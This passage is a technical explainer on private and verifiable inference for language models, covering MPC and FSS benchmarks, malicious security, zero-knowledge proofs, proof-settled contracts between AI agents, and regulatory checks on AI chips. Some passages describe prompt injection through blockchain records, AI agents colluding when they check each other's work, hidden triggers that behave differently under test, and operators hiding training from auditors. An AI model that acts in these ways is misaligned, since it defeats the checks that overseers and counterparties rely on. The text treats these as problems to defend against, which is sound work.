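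A full table would be far too big for real models, where numbers have about 50 bits. FSS compresses the table into a short key from which a server can compute its share of any row. For some functions, the key grows with the number of bits instead of the number of rows. But each key contains one mask and works only once, so every activation in every query needs a new key.

### Sigma and FuseFSS

*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) used FSS to run Llama-2-13B on two machines, each with one A6000 GPU, over a local link of 9.4 gigabits a second. One pass over 128 tokens took 38 seconds and 18.9 GB of traffic. Accuracy on a word-prediction test was 72.99%, against 73.14% for the ordinary model. The system hides the weights and the input. Much of its speed comes from redesigned functions. For GELU, a common activation function, Sigma needs a table of 256 rows, compared with 2⁵⁰ for an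 earlier method.

The 38 seconds do not include preparation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) gives the size of Sigma's keys as 255 GB per query for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 and 419 GB for the 13-billion-weight version. Sending 419 GB over Sigma's own link would take about six minutes.

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, replaced Sigma's separate protocol for each function with a common one. Their compiler cuts each function into intervals and describes it by a simple polynomial on each. One set of keys gives the servers shares of the comparison results they need, and another gives them shares of the coefficients for the right interval. Neither server learns which interval it was. They ran both systems on the same equipment, with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU for each server:

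| Model | Weights | Tokens | Delay with Sigma | Delay with FuseFSS | Traffic per server, FuseFSS | Keys per query, FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 128 | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 128 | 1.42 s | 1.07 s | 0.78 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 128 | 6.33 s | 5.12 s | 3.92 GB | 65.7 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | – | 134 GB |
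| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | – | 160 GB |

Softmax, GELU, normalisation and rounding took 56% of the time when Sigma ran BERT-base, a Google model that classifies text, although nearly all of the model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. FuseFSS reduced that share to 42%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the keys for a single pass are about ten times as large as the model's 16-bit weights.

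FuseFSS's speed advantage over Sigma shrinks on slower networks. It was 29% faster on BERT-base in the test setup, but Ma and colleagues project a gain of only 16% over a local network and 11% over a long-distance one, where both systems spend most of their time waiting for data. Traffic also grows faster than the length of the text, because the model computes an attention score for every pair of tokens. Going from 32 to 512 tokens, 16 times as many, raised BERT-base's traffic 35-fold.

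These delays are for one pass, which gives a generative model one new token. A zero-knowledge prover needs only one pass for a whole answer because it works from the finished text. Under MPC, the servers use the protocol to generate the text, so they must work token by token. If they repeated the whole pass for each token, a 100-token answer from Llama-3.1-8B would take about 18 minutes and 16 TB of keys. Keeping shares of earlier attention data would save some of this work. PUMA, a three-server system in Das and colleagues' comparison, takes 164 seconds for each additional token from a 7-billion-weight model, including preparation.

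### Replacing the second server with encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets someone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the customer and the provider can do the computation between themselves. In *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the customer encrypts its text and keeps the key. The provider multiplies the encrypted numbers by its own weights, which never leave its server.

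Encrypted arithmetic suits matrix products but not steps like softmax, so the provider and customer switch to secret shares for those steps. If the provider holds an encryption of 5, it adds a random number such as 60 and sends the result to the customer, who decrypts it to get 65. The provider keeps −60, which is 37 modulo 97, and the two shares add up to 5 modulo 97. After the softmax, they convert the result back into encrypted form.

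For BERT-base and 128 tokens, this takes 2.1 minutes on a fast local network and 8.9 minutes on a slow connection with long delays. The ordinary model takes 4.5 milliseconds on the same type of GPU, so the private version is roughly 30,000 times slower on the fast network.

### Comparing the published numbers

FuseFSS takes 1.15 seconds, about 1/110 of EncFormer's time on the same model and text length, but the two times aren't directly comparable. The 1.15 seconds exclude making and delivering the keys. FuseFSS also needs a dealer and two servers that don't collude, and Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, whereas EncFormer hides the weights and needs no outside helper.

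Das and colleagues found this problem in almost every pair of systems they compared. They recorded the conditions behind the results of 62 systems and checked whether each of the 1,891 possible pairs matched on eight criteria, including the type of model, the parties' assumed behaviour, the network and the overheads counted. Only 395 pairs involved the same kind of workload, and only one pair met all eight criteria, because one team had rebuilt the other's system. The figures for Sigma and FuseFSS in the table above can be compared because Ma and colleagues ran both, but a ranking assembled from different papers would mean little.

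The largest dense model in the 62 systems is still the 13-billion-weight Llama that Sigma ran in 2024. Das and colleagues treat two larger models separately. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, but only about 2.8 billion are active for each token, and FLUTE ran a 70-billion-weight model but encrypted only part of the computation. Extrapolating from Sigma's results to 405 billion weights gives about 6.4 minutes, 188 GB of traffic and 4.9 TB of keys for each pass. FlashProve has already produced zero-knowledge proofs for a model of this size.

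### How one server can change the answer

Fifty-five of the 62 systems, including Sigma, FuseFSS and EncFormer, offer only semi-honest security. They protect secrets from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. They provide no guarantees if a server departs from the protocol.

Such a server can corrupt a result. In the multiplication example, server 1 could announce 71 instead of 70, and the customer would reconstruct 36 with no sign that anything was wrong. A server can also push a result in the direction it wants without knowing the secrets. Suppose a model that screens loan applications gives "reject" a score of 4.1 and "approve" a score of 3.9. A server that adds 1 to its share of the "approve" score changes the decision to "approve".

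With a semi-honest protocol, the customer can rely on the answer only if both servers follow the protocol. A customer who wants to know which model ran is worse off than with a single provider, because either of two companies could have changed the result. Deviating from the protocol can also break secrecy. A server can learn whether a hidden value is negative by introducing an error that affects the answer only in that case, then watching whether the customer complains. In some client–server systems, a dishonest customer can use deliberate errors to recover the provider's weights.

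### Checks against a deviating server

A protocol with malicious security also protects against parties who deviate from it. The standard method attaches a tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key that neither server knows, and the servers hold shares of both the key and the tag. If the key is 10, for example, one server might hold 4 and the other 6. The tag of 35 is then 350, which is 59 modulo 97, and the servers might hold it as 20 and 39.

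Suppose server 1 again announces 71, so that the opened value is 36. Each server now takes its share of the tag and subtracts 36 times its share of the key:

Server 1: 20 − 36·4 = −124, or 70
Server 2: 39 − 36·6 = −177, or 17

The results should add up to zero but add up to 87. To hide the change, server 1 would have to add exactly 10 to its result, and since it doesn't know the key, it has a 1 in 97 chance of guessing that number. Both servers commit to their results before revealing them. Otherwise server 1 could wait to see server 2's 17 and answer 80.

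Real systems use a much larger field. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) works modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and gives each value three independent tags. This reduces the chance of an undetected error to about 2⁻¹⁴⁸, even over four billion batches of checks, but each server must store and process four numbers for each value instead of one.

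Most fast MPC systems work modulo a power of two such as 2⁶⁴, because processors handle whole numbers that way. With simple tags, a cheating server could add 2⁶³ to a value. The correct tag then changes by 2⁶³ if the key is odd and stays the same if it is even, so the server has a 50% chance of guessing the correct tag. To prevent this, designers have to use a prime modulus or carry extra bits.

*The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) describes protocols in which the servers run the ordinary semi-honest multiplications and verify them all in one batch at the end, instead of checking each value as they go. One technique turns a check on a list of products into a check on a list half as long, and repeating it soon leaves little to verify.

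Estimates of the total overhead vary. Xue and colleagues used a performance model, rather than a full run, to estimate the overhead of protections like those in Shark, an FSS system from 2025. For one BERT-base query, the prepared material grows from 17.1 GB to 37.6 GB. The delay on a local network is 43.9 seconds, compared with 18.8 seconds for a semi-honest system. Delivering the keys takes 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since added similar checks to a method whose comparison keys are half the usual size.

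Mosformer, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), has malicious security and runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as several semi-honest systems, counting only the time after the question arrives. Preparation, which that comparison leaves out, accounts for most of the delay in Xue and colleagues' estimate. Their own design generates the keys inside a protected module in each server, which cuts the estimated delay to 3.8 seconds. But the customer then has to trust the module's maker, as with hardware attestation.

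Even with these checks, a dishonest server can stop the run. When a check fails, the honest server withholds the result, so the customer gets no answer instead of a false one.

### When the servers collude

If the two servers pool their shares, they can read the question, the answer and any hidden weights. They can also reconstruct the tag key, which lets them change values without failing the check. If the key is 10, for example, they can add 1 to a value and 10 to its tag. Pooling shares leaves no trace in the protocol's messages, so the customer can't detect it.

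The dealer is a risk too. In the multiplication example, server 1 sees that x − a = 2. If the dealer tells server 1 that a = 3, the server learns that x = 5. Sigma and FuseFSS therefore need three parties to behave honestly, even though only two compute the answer.

The usual advice is to choose separate companies with no reason to cooperate. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, argue that this is hard to arrange in many deployments. A provider that means to cheat will choose a second server that will collude with it, if the choice is left to the provider. Splitting values among more servers helps, because with additive sharing all of them must collude to read a secret, but each extra server adds traffic. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, design a system in which several companies split their models among a group of servers. This system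 also assumes a limit on collusion.

A customer can avoid much of this problem by running one of the two servers itself, since it knows its own server won't collude with the provider's. If the protocol has malicious security, the customer can then trust that the computation on the shares was correct, whatever the provider does. But the customer needs a powerful GPU and hundreds of gigabytes of keys per query. It also needs either a dealer it trusts or a slower protocol that doesn't use one.

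### Tying the shares to the committed weights

Malicious security guarantees that the servers compute correctly on the shares they hold, but not that the shares come from the right model. If the developer splits a cheaper model's weights into shares, every tag will match and every check will pass, but the answer will come from the cheaper model. Xue and colleagues list this problem, called input substitution, among those that the standard definition of security permits.

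The developer's commitment can close the gap. Take the four weights 5, 6, 7 and 8 from the small layer that served to explain proofs. Opening their commitment at the random point (4, 3) gave

6·5 − 9·6 − 8·7 + 12·8 = 16

Each server can compute the same sum on its own shares without messaging the other, because the sum involves only additions and multiplications by known numbers. If server 1 holds 10, 20, 30 and 40, it gets 23, and if server 2 holds 92, 83, 74 and 65, it gets 90. The two results add up to 113, which is 16 modulo 97, so the shares match the commitment at that point. If the developer had changed any of the weights, the combined result would match the commitment at no more than about 2% of points, and in a large field the chance of a match would be negligible.

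The developer must choose the shares before anyone draws the point, and a random mask must hide the opened value because it would otherwise reveal an equation in the weights. The servers need to do this only once for each set of shares, because the tags then prevent either server from altering its part. If the servers work modulo a power of two and the commitment uses a prime modulus, they also need a way to convert between the two moduli.

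The commitment must also be to the version of the model that the servers run. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 40 approximate the model's functions and 14 change the model itself. EncFormer, for example, trains its models to work with simpler replacements for softmax and normalisation. Its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points below the standard model's on one of three language tests, and at most 1 point below on the other two. A commitment to the original weights and functions would not match a run of the modified model.

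### Convincing someone who wasn't there

Even when both servers follow the protocol, an outsider gets no evidence that they did. A journalist who receives the shares 70 and 62 can add them to get 35, but the servers could just as easily have sent 71 and 62. The tags don't help, because the two servers together know the whole key and can make a valid tag for any value. They could even invent the record of an entire run that never happened.

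Publicly auditable MPC, which Baum, Damgård and Orlandi introduced in 2014, adds evidence that anyone can check. The servers publish commitments to their shares and a record of every value they open. The commitments are points on an elliptic curve, and adding two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. On a toy curve with 97 points and a fixed point G, server 1 publishes 60·G and server 2 publishes 42·G. Anyone can add these to get 102·G, which equals 5·G. Real schemes also add a random term, because otherwise an outsider could find the 5 by trying small numbers.

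An auditor can repeat every addition on the commitments and check that the opened values 2 and 3 match them. The servers can't pass this audit with a false result, even if they all collude, provided the triples and their commitments were generated honestly. But the auditor has to redo the whole computation on curve points. This takes far longer than running the model and is impractical for a language model, which needs billions of multiplications per token.

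Collaborative zkSNARKs make the audit short. A zkSNARK normally has one prover who knows all the secrets. Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, showed how several parties who each hold part of a secret can jointly make one proof that an outsider checks like any other. They treat the prover's program as one more calculation to run under MPC. The servers

- run the model on shares, so that they also hold every intermediate value in shares;
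- commit to their own shares and add the resulting curve points, which gives an ordinary commitment to the combined values;
- hash that public commitment to get the next random number, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform;
- compute the rest of the proof on shares and open only the finished messages.

Producing a joint proof adds surprisingly little overhead because most of a curve-based prover's work is summing curve points, which each server can do on its own shares. The hashing doesn't require MPC either, because it uses only public messages. Over a link of 3 gigabits a second, Ozdemir and Boneh found that a joint proof took about as long as an ordinary one when a majority of the provers were honest, and about twice as long when all but one could be malicious. Hash-based systems such as FlashProve are a worse fit because they hash the secret values, and computing a hash on shares takes a great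 many multiplications.

In Ozdemir and Boneh's design, each party does about as much work as a single prover would. A successor, zkSaaS (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), packs several values into each share, so adding servers reduces the work each one does. However, it requires a larger proportion of the servers to be honest.

With a joint proof, servers that all collude can still read the secrets, but they can't prove a false statement, because the proof's soundness doesn't depend on who made it. The statement being proved can also include the developer's published commitment to the weights, which rules out input substitution.

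For a language model, the first step, running the model on shares, takes the most resources. A provider that is allowed to read the questions can skip this step and make an ordinary proof alone. Joint proofs are useful when no single organisation may see both the weights and the questions, for example when an auditor wants to keep a benchmark secret so it can reuse the questions. At FuseFSS's speed for Llama-3.1-8B, a test of 1,000 short questions with one-token answers would take about three hours and 160 TB of keys. This estimate excludes making the proof and protecting against a server that deviates from the protocol.

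## A contract between AI agents settled by proof

A program can check a proof and then act on the result, for example by releasing a payment. Two companies whose AI agents deal with each other could use this to bind both agents to an agreement without a court or a trusted go-between.

Suppose each company has a data feed that the other would like to use. Both agents decide at the same time whether to share their feed or withhold it. The payoffs are:

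| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. A does better by withholding either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by sharing. Promising to share doesn't help, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

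### Binding each agent to a program

Now suppose the companies use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can control money or access rights. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep and check. Each company publishes a commitment to its agent's program, which consists of the model's weights and its written instructions. The contract accepts a move only with a proof that the committed program produced it from the input the contract specified. The contract also controls access to both feeds, so an accepted move takes effect.

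This isn't enough to make the agents cooperate. Company A can commit to the instruction "always withhold" and later supply a valid proof that its program withheld. The commitment hides the instruction from Company B, so Company B's program can't respond to it. Choosing a hidden program is then the same as choosing a move, and both companies choose to withhold.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general version of this. A player has undetectable deviations, in their terms, if it can always swap its program for one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other side. If both players can do this, and each settles on one definite program, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which here means 1 each.

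The result changes when the programs can read each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and withholds otherwise. If both companies submit it, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program withholds, so B gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing only its own program, so Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

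If the commitments contain no random padding, the contract can compare them and tell both programs whether they match, without either company revealing its program. But each company must also know that the program withholds when the commitments differ. If the program shares with everyone, B can replace its copy with "always withhold" and get 5. Two companies that rent the same closed model can see that their commitments are equal without knowing how the model will treat a different program.

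An exact match is also fragile, since one extra comma in B's instructions leaves both companies with 1. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that shares with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. If that probability is 5%, a company that always withholds gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, still much less than 3. Two such programs simulate each other until one happens to share outright, which takes about 20 nested runs on average. If the programs were language models, each run would need a proof.

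In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe agents that try to prove facts about the other program's source code instead of simulating it. These agents can cooperate with programs that differ from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues study a similar program that shares only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set limit, that the other program will share with it. If the limit is high enough, two copies of this program both find the proof and share, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. These proofs are found before a program acts and concern what it will do, whereas a proof of inference covers one run that has already happened.

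Making cooperation possible doesn't guarantee it or make it fair. Tennenholtz shows that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in this game. In one such equilibrium, A always shares and B shares a third of the time, so A averages 1 and B averages 4.33. Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI agents that people use to check each other's work, where cooperation amounts to collusion. In their experiments, agents that could see more of each other cooperated more.

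### Proving how a hidden program behaves

For the two companies to reach 3 each, several conditions have to hold:

- each company fixes its program before the moves and can't replace it afterwards;
- each knows how the other's program treats a partner who has accepted the deal and one who has not;
- the contract can carry out the moves itself;
- a company that departs from the deal ends up with less than 3.

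A hidden model doesn't meet the second condition, but in a game this small, proofs can supply the missing knowledge. The contract can limit the input to one word, "yes" if the other company has accepted the deal and "no" if it hasn't. To accept, a company files two proofs, showing that its committed program answers "share" to "yes" and "withhold" to "no". Because the program has only two possible inputs, these proofs cover everything it can do while keeping its weights secret. If both companies file, both programs receive "yes" and share. If B doesn't file, A's program receives "no" and withholds.

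Two lines of public code could do the same job as this model. A deposit would be simpler still, and nobody would have to prove anything about a model. If each company pays in 3 and loses it by withholding, then withholding yields 5 − 3 = 2 against a partner who shares and 1 − 3 = −2 against one who doesn't. Sharing yields 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so sharing is better either way.

Proofs of inference are more useful when the contract can't evaluate the agents' conduct by itself. Suppose A's agent writes a market report for B, and B owes payment only if the report meets the brief. The companies can agree on a model as judge and commit to its weights and instructions. The contract pays when it receives a proof that the judge accepted the report. If the judge is an open model, both sides can test it before they sign.

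### Committing to secret rules

Sometimes one side has a good reason to keep its rules secret. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, recall that Goethe left a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. The publisher could then offer exactly that much. The paper shows how a seller can avoid relying on a lawyer by committing to hidden rules, proving that they have some agreed property, and later proving that the outcome followed them.

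Their simplest example is a single hidden price. Say the price is 5, or 101 in binary, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. For each digit, the seller picks a secret exponent and publishes a power of 2 if the digit is 0 or a power of 3 if it is 1:

first digit, 1: 3⁴ = 81, or 12
second digit, 0: 2⁷ = 128, or 13
third digit, 1: 3² = 9

The buyer sees 12, 13 and 9. The buyer can't work out the first digit from the 12, because 12 is also 2¹⁰. A seller who knew both exponents could later claim either digit. But with numbers of realistic size, finding the second exponent (a discrete logarithm) is believed to be infeasible.

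Now the buyer offers 3. The price is higher than 3 exactly when its first digit is 1, so the seller proves in zero knowledge that it knows an exponent that turns 3 into 12. The buyer learns only that the price is above 3. For an auction with more complicated rules, the seller can also prove beforehand that bidders do best by stating their true values. Canetti and colleagues prove that this approach works for any kind of rules, and a smartwatch could do the computation in their basic examples.

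In principle, a company could use the same approach to show that its hidden agent always honours a certain kind of deal. But zero knowledge only hides a proof that the company already has. A pricing rule takes a few lines, and its designer can prove things about it for every possible bid, but no known method can prove that a large language model will follow such a rule for every possible text. The method also detects broken promises but doesn't prevent them, so someone still has to impose a penalty.

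### Replacing a mediator

A go-between can also coordinate the agents' moves. In the game of Chicken, each agent can yield or push. If both yield, they get 4 each. If only one pushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both push, they get nothing. Without a go-between, the only stable arrangement that treats the agents alike is for each to choose its move by flipping a coin, which gives each 2.5 on average.

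A mediator can do better. It picks one of three outcomes at random (both yield, only A pushes, only B pushes) and tells each agent only its own move. An agent told to push knows that the other will yield, so it does best to push, which gets it 5. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or push. It averages 2.5 whether it obeys or not, so it has no reason to disobey. Each agent now averages (4 + 5 + 1)/3, or about 3.33.

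Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, replace the mediator with a form of secure two-party computation:

- A shuffles the three pairs of moves, encrypts every move and sends B the list.
- B picks one pair, re-encrypts A's move in it so that A can't tell which pair it came from, and sends it back.
- A decrypts this move and learns what to do.
- A reveals B's move in every pair, in the shuffled order, and B reads the one in the pair it picked.

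Along the way, zero-knowledge proofs show that A encrypted the right list and that B's message came from it. If one agent catches the other cheating, it pushes, and the cheater gets at most 1.

In Chicken the threat to push is believable, because an agent that pushes gets 5 if the other gives way. In other games, punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, who might not go through with it. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on such empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* describes a variant that avoids them for some games.

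A mediator's advice can't make the data-feed deal work, because each agent does better by withholding its feed whatever the mediator advises. Dodis and colleagues stress that cryptography can't force the final move, since even a player caught cheating can still choose whatever suits it best. The contract has to enforce the deal, by controlling the feeds or holding a deposit.

### Checking a proof on a blockchain

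On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, every computer that checks the ledger repeats each contract's work, so users pay for every operation. Gas is the unit of work. A simple payment takes 21,000 gas. Checking a Groth16 proof, which is short, takes roughly 200,000 gas, or about 60 cents if a unit of gas costs a billionth of an ether and an ether is worth $3,000. Both prices change constantly. A fee of this size is small for a valuable contract but large for an agent that makes thousands of tiny decisions.

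A 19 MB FlashProve proof is far too big to check this way. Ethereum charges at least 16 gas for nearly every byte a user sends, so just delivering the proof would take about 300 million gas. Since December 2025, Ethereum has limited each transaction to about 16.8 million. Checking the proof would also take too long, since it needs 21 seconds on one processor thread and Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds.

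The company would therefore need a second proof, showing that FlashProve's verifier accepted the first one for a given commitment, input and output. A Groth16 proof of this is only a few hundred bytes. But checking the first proof takes 21 seconds, or tens of billions of processor steps, and the second proof has to cover them all. Groth16 also brings back the drawbacks of curve-based systems, and a fault in either proof system could let a false claim through. The alternative is a challenge period, as in opML.

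Slow proofs also let an agent's owner wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to complete a trade. Suppose the agent's model decides to sell something at 100 and the proof takes five minutes. If the market price rises to 103, the owner can discard the proof and sell elsewhere. If it falls to 97, the owner can submit the proof and collect 100. The buyer loses in both cases. A deposit of more than 3 would remove the incentive to discard the proof, but the contract's deadline has to allow for the slowest honest prover, and a longer deadline requires a larger deposit because prices can move further.

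Proving only a random sample of decisions saves most of the computation but also requires larger deposits. In the simulated design of Chan and colleagues, the contract keeps a register of approved models and takes the deposit of a provider that fails a check. Cheating stops paying when

(1 − P)·G < P·L

where P is the chance of detection, G is the gain from a false answer and L is the deposit. If the contract demands a proof for 1% of answers, the deposit has to be more than 99 times the gain.

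### Standards and deployments

Developers have proposed several common formats for such contracts, known as ERCs (Ethereum Requests for Comments). *ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025), a draft, describes a public register of model commitments and a function that takes a model's number, a commitment to the input, the output and a proof. The function cancels the transaction if the proof fails. The owner of an entry may be able to replace the commitment but keep the number, so a contract that stores only the number could end up using a different model. Aryaethn advises storing the hashes too. The draft's sample code has a placeholder that always returns "true" instead of the real check, so a contract that copied it unchanged would accept any proof.

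*ERC-7007* (Yu et al., 2023) defines tokens for AI-generated content, such as a picture that a named model made from a given prompt. The issuer can rely on either a zero-knowledge proof or a challenge period. The standard recommends a commitment to the model but leaves its form to the issuer, so a buyer has to read the issuer's code to learn what the check covers.

Another draft, *ERC-8274* by the developer JimmyShi22, proposes one interface for all kinds of evidence, including zero-knowledge proofs, challenge periods, hardware attestation and signatures from a group. Developers wouldn't need separate code for each kind, but every kind returns the same "true", so a contract that doesn't also check which kind it received could accept a signature where its users expected a mathematical proof. Participants in JimmyShi22's discussion report that a contract has already paid a bounty through this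 interface, though the payment appears to have relied on signatures, not on a proof that a model ran.

*Toward Web 4.0*, a May 2026 survey by Xia, Li and colleagues, reports that zero-knowledge proofs of models were still at the research stage on blockchains, with limited production use, while the industry mostly used hardware attestation. Only two of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents were final.

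### From a proved run to a kept promise

In the market-report deal, a valid proof shows that the committed judge output "accept" for a certain text. B may still have received a different report from the one given to the judge. The proof can rule this out by also showing that the judge's input has the same hash as the file B received. It is harder to establish that the report is true. If it cites sales figures, the contract can require a signature from the company that published them, and the proof can include a check of that signature, but B then relies on the publisher's honesty.

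Even genuine input can be harmful. A participant in the ERC-8274 discussion points out that agents read blockchain records that other people write. If someone hides an instruction to the model in such a record, the proof still passes because the model ran correctly on its input. A signature shows who wrote a text but not whether it is safe to read. The contract can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, for example by capping each payment.

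The software around the model can also change the result, because it assembles the prompt, calls tools such as web search, and turns the model's reply into a payment. A broader proof can cover this software too, using systems such as SP1 that prove the execution of ordinary programs. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the proof can at best show that the server signed the tool's reply.

The draft standard *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) makes such a wider statement about an agent's actions. An operator commits to a hidden set of rules. Fatonie and colleagues compare the scheme to a company expense card, whose issuer keeps its fraud rules secret because publishing them would help people evade them. Before an agent acts, a proof shows that a fixed rule-checking program applied the operator's rules to this exact action and allowed it. The permission names who may carry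 out the action, expires at a set time and works only once. Fatonie and colleagues warn that the proof doesn't show that the rules are correct or fair, and an operator could commit to a single rule that allows everything.

A seller could also run the judge many times and submit only the answer it likes. If the judge accepts a poor report 10% of the time, the seller needs ten attempts on average, and the proof will be valid because the judge really did give that answer. The contract can prevent this by fixing the entire input, drawing any random numbers after the seller has delivered the report, and allowing one answer per report. ERC-7992 recommends adding a one-time number to the input to prevent reuse of old proofs. The contract should choose this number, because if the seller chooses it and the model sees it, each new number gives the seller another attempt. ERC-7007 allows only one token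 per prompt, but this doesn't prevent repeated attempts, since changing even a comma makes a new prompt.

One correct judgment doesn't show how the judge will treat the next report. A certain phrase in a report might make the judge accept it regardless of the rest. Duclaux and colleagues note that when one side can only test the other's program on sample inputs, the program can behave differently on all other inputs without detection. Testing helps only if the program can't distinguish tests from real use. A proved score on secret test reports gives B an estimate of how often the judge is right, but a rare trigger would probably not appear in the test. Proving more about a single run doesn't close this gap. B can reduce the risk by limiting how much money depends on one judgment and giving a person the right to appeal.

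Finally, the proof may never arrive. If the contract in the data-feed game treats silence as withholding, B can wait until A's program has shared, send nothing and collect 5. The contract should therefore open neither feed until it has both proofs, so that silence leaves both companies with 1. In the market-report deal, either company should be able to file the proof, because B could otherwise avoid paying by never running the judge. Either company can make the proof if the judge is an open model, but if it is closed, only its developer can, so both companies depend on the developer's cooperation.

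A deposit discourages companies from withholding a proof, but the contract can't distinguish a company that refuses to send one from a company whose GPU has failed. If 1% of honest proofs miss the deadline and the deposit is 10, honest companies lose an average of 0.1 per deal. A longer deadline could reduce this loss, but it would again give a dishonest company more time to wait and see whether the deal still suits it.

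## Limits on AI development: can proofs show that rules were kept?

A regulator could ask a data centre for the same kind of evidence that an agent provides under a contract. To slow AI development while people keep using existing models, a government, or two rival governments that have signed a treaty, could rule that certain chips may only serve approved models and may not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checks on such a rule "inference-only verification" and notes that they could support a coordinated global pause on training.

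Anthropic suggests adding proofs of inference to a toolkit for checking limits on the pace of AI development, and Constantin reports that regulators could use them to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that includes speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. But Amodei opposes a complete pause, and a rule that allows only inference bans all training on the chips it covers. A regime that allowed some training would also need proofs or other checks of training, which Lui considers more demanding.

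### Steps for a regulator

With FlashProve or a successor, enforcement could go like this:

- The developer commits to a model's weights. Outside evaluators test the model and demand a proof with each test answer, so they know that the commitment belongs to the model they tested. The regulator then adds the commitment to a public register.
- Every day, the data centre's operator publishes the top hash of a Merkle tree that covers each prompt, each reply and the model that wrote it.
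- The regulator then draws random numbers and picks entries from the tree.
- The operator sends a proof for each entry by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a violation.
- The regulator checks the proofs against the register on its own computers.

If the proofs pass, the sampled replies came from approved models. The regulator never sees the weights, but checking a FlashProve proof requires the prompt and the reply, so the regulator would read some customers' messages. The operator could avoid this by hashing the text and making a second proof that a valid FlashProve proof exists for the text with that hash, but this would take more computation.

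### Why the regulator has to sample

FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. If the same GPUs serve and prove, and the operator proves a share p of its answers at an overhead of R, the share of GPU time left for serving is

1/(1 + p·R)

| Answers proved | GPU time left for serving |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 to 1.4% |
| 10% | 10 to 13% |
| 1% | 51 to 59% |
| 0.1% | 91 to 93% |

Proving every answer would therefore leave about 1% of the computing power for customers. Even if the overhead on long replies is only 17-fold, less than 6% would be left.

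A regulator looking for large-scale violations needs few proofs. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100 GPUs processes 6 trillion tokens a day, and an unapproved model wrote 0.1% of the listed answers. A random sample of 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that model. At FlashProve's speed, 3,000 proofs of short texts would take under 8 of the site's 240,000 daily GPU-hours, and one processor thread could check them in about 18 hours. For this purpose, the prototype's limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger obstacle than its overhead.

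### Work that the operator leaves off the list

Now suppose the operator serves approved models on 7,000 of its GPUs and secretly trains a new model on the other 3,000. Every answer on the list is genuine, so every proof would pass, even if the regulator demanded one for every answer. A proof shows that a certain computation gives a certain result, but it can't rule out that other computations took place.

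A proof that a training run stayed under a limit doesn't show that the developer did no further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk in models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could prove a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, then continue training the same weights in secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the regulator's task in two. The regulator has to verify that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Proofs of inference help with the declared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, the regulator needs a count of the chips, an upper limit on what they can do, and evidence that the declared work fills that capacity.

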